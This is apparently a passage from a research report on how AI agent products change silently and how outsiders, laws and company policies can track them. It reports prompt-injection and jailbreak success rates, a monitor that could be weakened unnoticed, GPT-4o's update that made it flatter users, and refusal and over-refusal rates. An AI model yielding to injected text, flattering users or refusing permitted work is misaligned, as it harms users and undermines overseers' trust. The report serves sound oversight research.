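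Even the last results from the retired evaluation aren't directly comparable with November's. Anthropic originally tested the models without extended thinking, but users can't turn thinking off in Fable 5, so the company enabled it for all the models. The model that graded the November results was also no longer available, so Anthropic replaced it with a stronger grading system and manually reviewed the successful attacks, which reduced false positives.

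The success rates from November 2025 onwards count only attacks that the model encountered. An agent may never open the page containing the attack, and Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks than the other models in the 2026 test. The percentages therefore measure how a model handles malicious text, but the risk in a whole task also depends on which pages the agent opens.

Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5 but never against Mythos 5, even though the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic found that the successful attacks were all in low-severity scenarios but didn't say why the results differed. Fable 5 could hand some requests to Opus 4.8, which may explain the difference, or the few successes may have been chance.

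Anthropic also changed how much the agent could do without asking. In August 2025, it described user permissions and confirmations as the first line of defence. By general availability, Claude approved actions automatically by default if a classifier judged them safe and consistent with the user's request. The pilot's autonomous-mode tests were therefore closer to the later default than to how Anthropic wanted people to use the product in 2025.

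The product's help page gives another attack success rate, less than 0.08%, and names Opus 4.8 as the model. The page also describes automatic approval, so Anthropic has probably edited it since general availability. But its description of the attacks resembles the November 2025 test, and the general availability announcement has no separate result for Opus 4.8. A reader comparing 0.08% with Fable 5's 0.3% could wrongly conclude that the newer model is easier to attack.

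### Worse answers from the same models

Claude's behaviour has also changed noticeably even when its models stayed the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained of poor or inconsistent answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes these to three faults in the systems that ran the models.

One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. The second fault, a server misconfiguration, corrupted some of the output. The third was a compiler bug that interfered with how the model chose its next word on Google's TPU chips.

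FAUN.dev dates the first repairs to September 2 and 4. Anthropic fixed the compiler bug for Opus 3 on September 12 and the routing fault on Amazon's Bedrock service on September 18. The company's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on September 17, when some Bedrock customers may still have had the fault.

Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases hadn't revealed the problem. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which helped to hide them. The compiler bug was also erratic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A system card could not have warned users, because it described tests of a properly working model.

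The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 were made to the product itself, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that they did not affect the developer interface. The lower reasoning effort lasted almost five weeks, until April 7. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and the instruction to keep answers short lasted four days.

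When Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, it explained the change in the product. Users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default after complaints.

The bug was much harder to find. It had gone unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it difficult to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, and credited users who had sent reports or posted reproducible examples.

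The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing before Anthropic added it alongside a new model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic detected the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. If the company used the launch-day system prompt for the model's Claude Code safety test, the result applied to a configuration that lasted four days.

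Anthropic would not normally publish a new card for any of the three changes. The company measured their effect on the quality of Claude Code's work but reported no safety results, so it is unclear whether they made Claude Code less safe. The bug is the most worrying, since an agent that loses its earlier reasoning could also lose its reason for deciding against a risky step.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to be more gradual in introducing changes that might reduce intelligence. This would directly address one of the causes. But the company didn't promise to publish the results or include safety tests, so users may still have to rely on announcements and their own experience.

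### Risk reports covering all models

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together and describe its safeguards in depth. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models and actions as of July 15. When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it explains in the model's card how the model changes the latest overall assessment.

A risk judgement in a model card can go out of date even if the model has not changed. In the June 30 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model pursuing the wrong aims, as "very low". By September, the company had raised its overall assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, which it had discussed in the August report. Someone who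 read only the Sonnet 5 card wouldn't know about the change, although the overall rating doesn't necessarily apply to Sonnet 5 by itself.

The risk report is less useful for checking a particular product. Its chapter on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a second model, with about a page on the others. The chapter also has about a page on catastrophic harm from customers' use of the models, and much more on use inside Anthropic. Its headings include models and types of threat, but not Claude Code or Claude in Chrome. This makes sense for a report on catastrophic risks, since a browser agent sending a private email to the wrong person would not normally be catastrophic.

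### What different users can find out

Someone using a new model in Claude Code has the best information. The model card names the model, specifies whether Anthropic tested it with the product's system prompt and production safeguards, and includes new severe-risk assessments. The user can answer two of the four questions from this one document: whether it names the right model and whether its tests apply to that model.

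Claude in Chrome users have a harder time finding out which model they are using. Anthropic's general availability announcement includes results for several models but doesn't specify which one the extension uses by default. Users who know their model can look for its browser tests in its model card.

Users of an older model can still read about its release tests in the original card, and later cards may include the model in their comparisons. The 2026 Chrome results are useful to Opus 4.5 users because they show that the November figure was far too optimistic against stronger attacks. But Anthropic doesn't give a success rate for Opus 4.5 with the newer action classifier, so those users can't tell how well the current safeguards protect them. Anthropic did measure this for Sonnet 4 in the November 2025 test.

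The cards are least useful to users when the product changes but the model stays the same. Anthropic does revise the cards after publication. The December 2025 change log for its Opus 4.5 card (2025) lists corrected typos, clearer explanations and a link to a code repository. The company also revised its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a safeguard changed. But a Claude Code user in March 2026 had to look outside the model's card to learn about the lower effort setting, and could not have learned about the bug from any Anthropic document until the company found it.

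## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

The users who complained about Claude Code in March 2026 had little evidence beyond their impressions. An outsider can get better evidence by sending a product the same prompts at two different times and comparing the answers.

Asking the product which model it runs on is easier but rarely conclusive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. Instructing other companies' models to claim to be Meta's Llama often misled testers.

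Comparing single answers from two dates can't show whether a model has changed, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester needs many answers from each date to check whether chance could explain the difference. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, measured this variation for GPT-3.5. When they ran the same opinion survey twice on each version, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March 2023 version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, far more than chance would produce.

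### One test, step by step

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether companies that resell access to AI models secretly substitute cheaper ones. The same steps can compare one product at two dates, with the earlier answers as the reference.

1. Choose a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a colour or a number. Models have different favourites, even when the prompt asks for a random choice.
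2. Ask each question many times and count the answers. Miao and colleagues used five questions, with 1,000 answers to each for the reference and 50 for each later check.
3. For each question, pool the two samples to estimate the counts that each would have if nothing had changed.
4. Measure how far the real counts are from the expected ones, adding up this quantity over every answer in both samples:

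   χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

5. Convert the result to a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work.
6. Combine the p-values from all the questions, and report a change if the combined value is 5% or less.

Suppose a model picks red 60 times, blue 30 times and green 10 times in March, then 40, 35 and 25 times in June. The expected counts for each month are 50, 32.5 and 17.5. This gives a χ² of about 10.8 and a p-value of about 0.0045, so chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one comparison in 200. If the other four questions each had a p-value of 0.5, the combined p-value would be about 0.02. The formula for combining them gives the most weight to the smallest p-values, because a change may show up in only one or two questions.

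Miao and colleagues tried the test on every pairing of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per check.

But the test also reacts to changes other than a model swap. The researchers altered the instructions or settings in 26 ways while keeping the model the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the checks after small alterations. GPT-6 Sol failed every check after larger alterations, such as giving it a persona. A failed check is therefore evidence that something changed, but not that the developer replaced the model.

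Someone who tests an unchanged product every day at a 5% significance threshold should expect a false alarm about once every 20 days. A regular tester needs a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

### From ChatGPT's "drift" to hidden substitutions

In July 2023, Chen and colleagues drew wide attention to changes in ChatGPT's models. They compared dated snapshots that OpenAI offered to developers and found that two versions with the same public name could behave very differently. Because the snapshots were dated, the study didn't uncover a silent change. These are the GPT-4 results from the revised version of the study.

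| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that ran correctly exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code that ran correctly once extra text was gone | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Same questions answered under a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |

The two rows about code lead to opposite conclusions because the June version often put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running, but the code itself had improved. The first version of the study reported only that less of the code ran.

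The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised this scoring and found a similar fault in the maths test, which had used only prime numbers. When tested on composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The essay concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable.

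Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still did much better. But they drew from all composites in a range, most of which are divisible by 2 or 3. The essay's test was harder because it excluded numbers with small factors. The March version may have been better only at spotting the easy cases. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

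The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of answers sampled from two sources, position by position, instead of scoring them. If the answers within each sample resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other sample, the two sources probably differ. A tester can estimate how often chance would produce such a gap by shuffling the answers between the samples many times and recalculating the gap each time.

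With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test detected modifications such as compressing a model to save memory at a median rate of 77.4%. It also usually detected further training on computer code, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 differed from the originals. One provider's version differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

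Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. Outsiders can't do this with the model in OpenAI's deep research. Their only reference is whatever answers they collected from the product before the change.

A provider can also hide a substitution by making it for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a Llama model and a compressed version of it. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test detected the mixture about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

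### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some developer interfaces report the highest of these probabilities, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored the log probabilities returned by 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x" and asked for one token. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they averaged them over 24 replies and compared the result with the average for the next 24. They reported a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

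The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked four providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it made changes regularly. None of the 37 occurred in the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself, but one occurred in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. This is modest evidence that OpenAI's models for developers stay fixed. The finding doesn't extend to ChatGPT's agent products, which the researchers didn't monitor.

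In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The main drawback is that the method needs probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. It uses prompts for which the model is almost evenly split between two options for the first token of its answer, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks. To find these prompts, the researchers sent random prompts three times each, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at its lowest, and kept those that produced different answers. For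 most services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, but the tester must be able to set the temperature, which ChatGPT's ordinary interface doesn't allow.

### How many trials a safety comparison needs

These methods are cheap because they look for any difference at all. It takes more work to establish that a particular safety rate has changed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number of trials needed for each version is approximately:

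n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) at 80%.

Smaller changes take more trials to confirm, as OpenAI's own figures show. o3 Operator refused 98% of high-stakes financial tasks and its successor, ChatGPT agent, refused 89%. Using the average of 93.5%, the formula gives about 117 trials per version to confirm that difference. When Operator moved from GPT-4o to o3, its susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, which would take about 2,900 trials per version to confirm. The gap is a third as wide, which alone multiplies the number of trials by nine, and rates nearer 50% vary more by chance, which increases it further.

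OpenAI had 31 prompt injection scenarios. With one attempt at each, a test could reliably detect a fall in susceptibility from 23% only if the new rate were close to zero. Running each scenario about 95 times would provide 2,900 attempts, but would still measure susceptibility to only those 31 attacks. Testing a claim about prompt injection in general requires many different attacks.

### Why agents are harder to test

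Usage limits make trial counts like these impractical for many agent products. ChatGPT agent allowed 40 or 400 messages a month, depending on the plan. At one message per trial, someone with the lower limit would have needed three months for 117 trials and six years for 2,900. Even with the higher limit, 2,900 trials would have taken more than seven months, and the product lasted only about a year. Several testers could pool their accounts, but they would have to check that they all had the same version.

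Agents also depend on things outside the developer's control. A shopping task can fail in June because the shop redesigned its checkout page in May. Testers can set up their own websites and email accounts and keep them unchanged, but this shows only how the agent behaves with those sites and accounts.

Long tasks magnify small differences in per-step accuracy. If steps are independent, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake in 67% of attempts. At 97% per step, this falls to 54%. A task still counts as only one trial, however many steps it has. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that an agent can reach the right answer by a faulty route, so testers need to examine its steps as well as the final result.

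Hidden system prompts are a common cause of false alarms. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added each of three system prompts, one of them a single space, to five otherwise unchanged models. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 comparisons. A second test, described in *DiFR* (2025), ranks each chosen token by how likely a reference model would have been to choose it. That test was wrong in eight of the comparisons.

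Wang and colleagues' own method was wrong in only one case. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar tools, and records which one it picks. With 20 such choices and 50 attempts at each, it distinguished the two models in all 630 possible pairs of 36 models. However, the researchers supplied the tools through a developer interface. Consumer products usually have a fixed set of tools, so an ordinary user couldn't easily run this test on them.

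Routing weakens even this method. When GPT-4o handled half of the requests and the smaller GPT-4o mini handled the rest, the test no longer found a difference from GPT-4o. Routing is a bigger problem for safety tests, because the developer may send exactly the requests that the tester cares about to a different model, as Anthropic does with some cybersecurity and biology requests to Claude Opus 5.5. A test of how the product handles those subjects would partly measure a model that handles few of the product's ordinary requests.

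### Safer, less safe or just different?

Detecting a change doesn't show whether a product has become safer. For example, a model's new answer to a question about its favourite colour doesn't indicate whether it will leak an email. The quick tests are best used to decide when to run slower safety tests.

Those results can be ambiguous too. In 2023, GPT-4 seemed to improve, becoming much harder to jailbreak and answering fewer sensitive questions, but it also answered less than a quarter of the opinion survey, down from 98%, and gave shorter explanations when it refused. Over the same months, GPT-3.5 answered more sensitive questions, up from 2% to 8%. A tester needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones to tell better judgement from general reluctance.

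A test can also miss an important change. Operator's prompt injection monitor acted only when it detected a suspicious screen, so if OpenAI had weakened the monitor, harmless multiple-choice questions would have produced the same answers as before.

### Update opacity

Even when users know that a system has changed, they may not understand how or why the update altered its reasoning or behaviour. Hatherley (2025) calls this problem "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*.

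In Hatherley's main example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives a diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient whose symptoms and history are the same in every relevant respect. The doctor can't assume the newer diagnosis is right, because an update can make a system worse at some cases. The same conflict can arise between two hospitals whose copies of the system received different updates. Users of GPT-5.6 Sol were in a similar position when ChatGPT and Codex ran different versions under one name.

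People learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and AI systems dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the users adjusted. With an agent, the adjustment period could be harmful. Someone who has learned that an agent always asks before sending an email may stop watching it, and an update could then make it ask less often.

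Hatherley objects to the view that users don't need to understand a system if tests show that it is reliable, because reliability depends on the group in question. A diagnostic system can be more reliable than doctors for the whole population but less reliable for patients with a particular disease.

Better documents could solve part of the problem. Hatherley discusses "dynamic model reporting", explanations of how versions differ, and updates designed to stay compatible with users' expectations, but finds that each has significant limitations or risks. If a dated document lists old and new scores side by side, users can see that an agent now asks for confirmation less often, but not why it treated one particular email differently.

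Average scores can also hide how much has changed. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell by about 4.5 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A document that reported the share of changed answers would be more useful to someone who had relied on the old version than one that reported only the two averages.

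### Records of edits to system cards

Outsiders can also monitor the safety documents for changes. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' published policies, began tracking OpenAI's GPT-5 system card page on July 6, 2026. By September 30, it had logged 20 edits.

ConductAtlas describes 15 of the edits, all of which changed links to other articles or the title's formatting. On September 7, for example, OpenAI removed a link to an article about a security incident and added three others. For the last five edits, the log lists only the number of sentences changed. As with ChatGPT agent's release notes, a recent edit date doesn't mean that OpenAI has revised the substance.

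The log covers only 13 sentences, which probably come from the web page that introduces the card. The full card is much longer, and OpenAI could revise a test result in it without changing those sentences.

A record of edits to a page also can't establish whether the product changed, since either can change without the other. For example, edits to the original Operator card's page would not have shown the move to o3. These records are more useful for preserving what a company used to say. If a developer rewrites a passage about a safeguard, as Anthropic had reason to do after making Fable 5's hidden restriction visible, readers can compare the new wording with an archived copy.

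## When laws and company policies require a new or revised document

Outside tests can reveal a change only after users have been exposed to it. A law can instead require developers to document a change when they make it. California, New York and the European Union all have such laws for the most powerful models. But the requirements apply mainly to the model, so a company can often switch an agent product to another model, or remove one of the product's safeguards, without having to publish a new document.

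### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

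The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

These requirements are narrow. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore comply without publishing any of the results that differed between versions of Operator, such as those on prompt injection, confirmations and over-refusal. The developer also doesn't have to list the products that run on the model, so deep research users couldn't tell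 from the reports which one applied to them.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer in effect sets its own threshold. It must publish a safety framework that explains how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". By contrast, a maker of medical devices can have a regulator approve its plan for future changes in advance. A large AI developer must follow its own framework and, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't.

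California's computing threshold doesn't establish how much retraining is substantial either. The law counts computing power used for later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so retraining can't take a frontier model out of the law's scope. A smaller model can fall outside the law altogether, however many people use the product built on it.

California's official review of the law may not clarify what "substantially modified" means. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the law doesn't require it to review "substantially modified".

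New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger as SB 53. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, developers' frameworks must explain, as under SB 53, when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure.

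New York has a better chance of getting a common definition of a substantial modification. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, IRMI's summary for the insurance industry, describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. The office could define the term in those rules.

### The European Union

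The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission can enforce these rules from August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter. That chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a category that generally starts at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

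Signatories keep two kinds of document. One is technical documentation of the model, which the European Commission (2025) expects them to keep "up-to-date". They must revise it for new versions of the same model and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. Such an archive would show which version of GPT-4o OpenAI used as the baseline in the Operator card. However, the public has no right to see it. Signatories provide it to the EU's AI Office on request and share part of it with companies that build on the model.

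The other document, a safety report called a Model Report, also goes to the AI Office. Signatories must revise it if they have reason to believe that their grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and a change in the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk. A developer that deliberately makes a change requiring a revision must finish the revision before releasing the change.

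The reference to integrations matters most for agent products, because it can apply when the model itself stays the same.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, the one-month exception could apply often.

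Signatories publish a summary of a Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A product change could therefore lead to a new assessment that the product's users never see.

### What the companies' own policies add

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to meet legal requirements and kept its older policy, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the broader triggers for new tests. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what its models can do, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also applies when a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, means earlier assessments no longer reasonably fit. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major" deployments, which leaves it considerable discretion over which deployments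 qualify.

Under the newer framework, OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. It publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches", but the framework does not commit it to doing the same for later updates.

OpenAI also doesn't explain in the document how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", even though it presents the document as the framework that SB 53 requires. The section on updating reports has the criteria described above, but OpenAI limits them to models subject to the EU's AI Act. It may use the same criteria in California, but it doesn't say so.

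Anthropic also separates its legal framework from its voluntary policy. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, so its explanation of a substantial modification belongs in that framework. Its voluntary policy is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

Under that policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

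Anthropic used to have a firmer schedule for retesting. Under the 2024 version of the policy, it repeated its comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training. The second trigger could catch a series of updates too small to justify a new assessment individually. The interval had originally been three months, but Anthropic found that this rushed testing, and it had once missed the deadline by three days.

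Anthropic's current policy has no such schedule. Each risk report must include test results for every model it covers, but Anthropic can analyse similar models together. Anthropic says its practice is to publish a system card or addendum "with each new model family release". It has published cards more often than that, but this wording doesn't clearly cover a retrained model in an existing family.

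Under Google DeepMind's policy, whether an updated model needs a new risk assessment depends mainly on its capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company policies with the EU Code, using version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 22, 2025. That version calls for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again for later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Its disclosure commitment is to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks, so a repeated assessment need not lead to a public document.

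### Three changes made today

The table shows what each set of rules would require if a large developer made one of three changes to an agent product in early December 2026. The RAISE Act would not yet apply, but from January 1 it should produce the same results as SB 53 unless New York adopts its own definition.

| Rules | Product moves to a model that already has a card | Model retrained under the same name | Safeguard removed, model unchanged |
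|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No new report | Public report if "substantially modified" | Probably no new report |
| EU Code | Revised report to the AI Office if the new use materially increases risk | Updated documentation, and a revised report if the risk assessment no longer holds | Revised report to the AI Office if the risk assessment no longer holds |
| OpenAI's policies | New tests if the old assessment no longer fits | Lighter tests possible, publication for "major" deployments | New assessment if the change is significant for severe risks |
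| Anthropic's voluntary policy | No separate document | Separate public analysis if "significantly more capable" | Noteworthy changes in the next public risk report |

**The product moves to an existing model.** This case is the clearest gap in the requirements. Suppose the developer released the model in its chat product two months ago, with a system card, and now uses it in a browser agent. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for uses that include "combination with other software". The developer already did that two months ago, so the model is no longer new. The developer therefore doesn't have to publish anything, even a note that the browser agent has changed models.

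The answer is less certain if the developer trains the model further for the product, as OpenAI did with o3 Operator. OpenAI described that additional training as limited, so it could probably have argued under a rule like SB 53 that the modification wasn't substantial.

Google DeepMind's trigger wouldn't clearly apply either, since a model it has already assessed doesn't become more capable by moving to another product. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most demanding here, because giving a chat model a browser and access to private accounts could count as a significant change in deployment. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it counts, and could run the tests without publishing the results.

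**The model is retrained under the same name.** Whether SB 53 requires a new or revised document depends on what "substantially modified" means. Because SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, a developer could reasonably treat a modification as substantial only if it might change that risk. On that reading, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably not qualify, nor would an update that made an agent ask for confirmation less often.

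The law could also be read more broadly, since it refers to a modified model and doesn't limit the phrase to dangerous capabilities. On that reading, a large amount of retraining could be enough by itself to require a new transparency report. But the developer's report might show only that the catastrophic risks were unchanged, and users would still learn nothing about confirmations.

Developers sometimes publish more than the narrow reading requires, as OpenAI did for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. But OpenAI published very little about the Atlas agent's new model in December 2025. SB 53 took effect only weeks later, but even if it had already applied, OpenAI could have argued that training against prompt injection was too limited a change to require a new document.

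That argument is harder to make for a model with a new version number. OpenAI's September 2026 announcements of GPT-6.1 Sol don't mention a safety document. If the model is above California's computing threshold and is either new or substantially modified, OpenAI had to publish a report "clearly and conspicuously" by the day of release. OpenAI may have published one, but it is hard to call a report conspicuous if the announcements don't mention it.

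**A safeguard is removed.** Removing a filter for dangerous biology requests is much more likely to affect the assessments that the laws and company policies cover than removing Operator's watch mode. The filter is aimed at catastrophic harm, whereas watch mode protected users from costly mistakes and data theft. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison describes their deployment safeguards as measures against the misuse of dangerous capabilities, which wouldn't include watch mode.

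Even removing the biology filter might not require a new transparency report in California. The law's definition of a frontier model depends on how the developer trained the model, and removing a separate filter doesn't change the training. One could argue that the filter is part of the model, because the law defines an AI model broadly, as an "engineered or machine-based system", but this reading seems weaker.

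If the developer had described the filter in its safety framework, removing it could also count as a material modification of the framework under SB 53. The developer would then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A framework written in general terms would avoid this requirement. OpenAI's, for example, refers to monitoring tools and classifiers without committing the company to a particular one.

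The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It is unclear whether leaving an old system card online would break this rule. The law exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which suggests that the card only had to be accurate when the developer published it. A developer that removed the filter and then referred users to the old card as a description of current protections would have a weaker defense.

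Anthropic's voluntary policy addresses this case most directly. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes, including temporary ones. It must also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

Anthropic can publish a risk report up to 30 days after the date it covers, and the next report up to six months later. If it removed a safeguard the day after the coverage date, the public might not see the change in a risk report for about seven months. Several of the products in earlier sections changed models more than once in that time.

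### Duties for models or for products?

Attaching these duties to models makes sense because the company that trained a model knows how it did so, can test it without safeguards, and can retrain it if the tests reveal a problem. A small company that builds a travel agent on someone else's model can do little of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Excluding them also makes it clear who is responsible and keeps the number of regulated companies small. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

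Model-based duties also avoid repetition. If ten products run on one model, ten reports on its knowledge of biology would add almost nothing to a single report. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly objected to reporting every six months under a draft of the EU Code, arguing that this would divert safety researchers into writing "redundant documentation". It proposed revising Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risks. The exceptions in the final Code partly meet this objection.

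These arguments are strong for catastrophic risks, which depend heavily on what the model can do, but weaker for the everyday risks of agents. In 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT Work access to some websites that require a login, and let deep research use connected apps automatically. Neither change required a new model or was likely to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would not have required a report on either.

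The argument about responsibility is also less convincing when the same company trains the model and runs the product. For example, the company could tell deep research users which existing card applies without duplicating any report. The gap is harder to close when the companies are separate. If a business platform lets customers choose among several developers' models, each developer may have a good report on its own model, but the California and New York laws don't require anyone to test the combination of platform and model that the customer uses.

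The EU Code addresses products only indirectly. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of general-purpose models "and not AI systems", but they are expected to consider the software that others may build a model into. SB 53 mentions such combinations mainly to limit liability for them. Harm from a model "in combination with other software" doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to it.

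Anthropic's 2025 proposal for federal law has a somewhat broader trigger. It would require a system card or similar document for a new model, or when a developer adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. Giving a chat model control of a browser could plausibly count, but removing watch mode would not, because that only takes away a protection.

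## Proposals for versioned product documentation

Developers can document each version of an agent product even if no law requires it. Researchers have proposed formats for these documents since 2018, but there is little evidence that companies keep them up to date. US medical device regulation is further ahead because it lets manufacturers agree with the regulator in advance on future changes and how to test them.

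### Version fields and change logs

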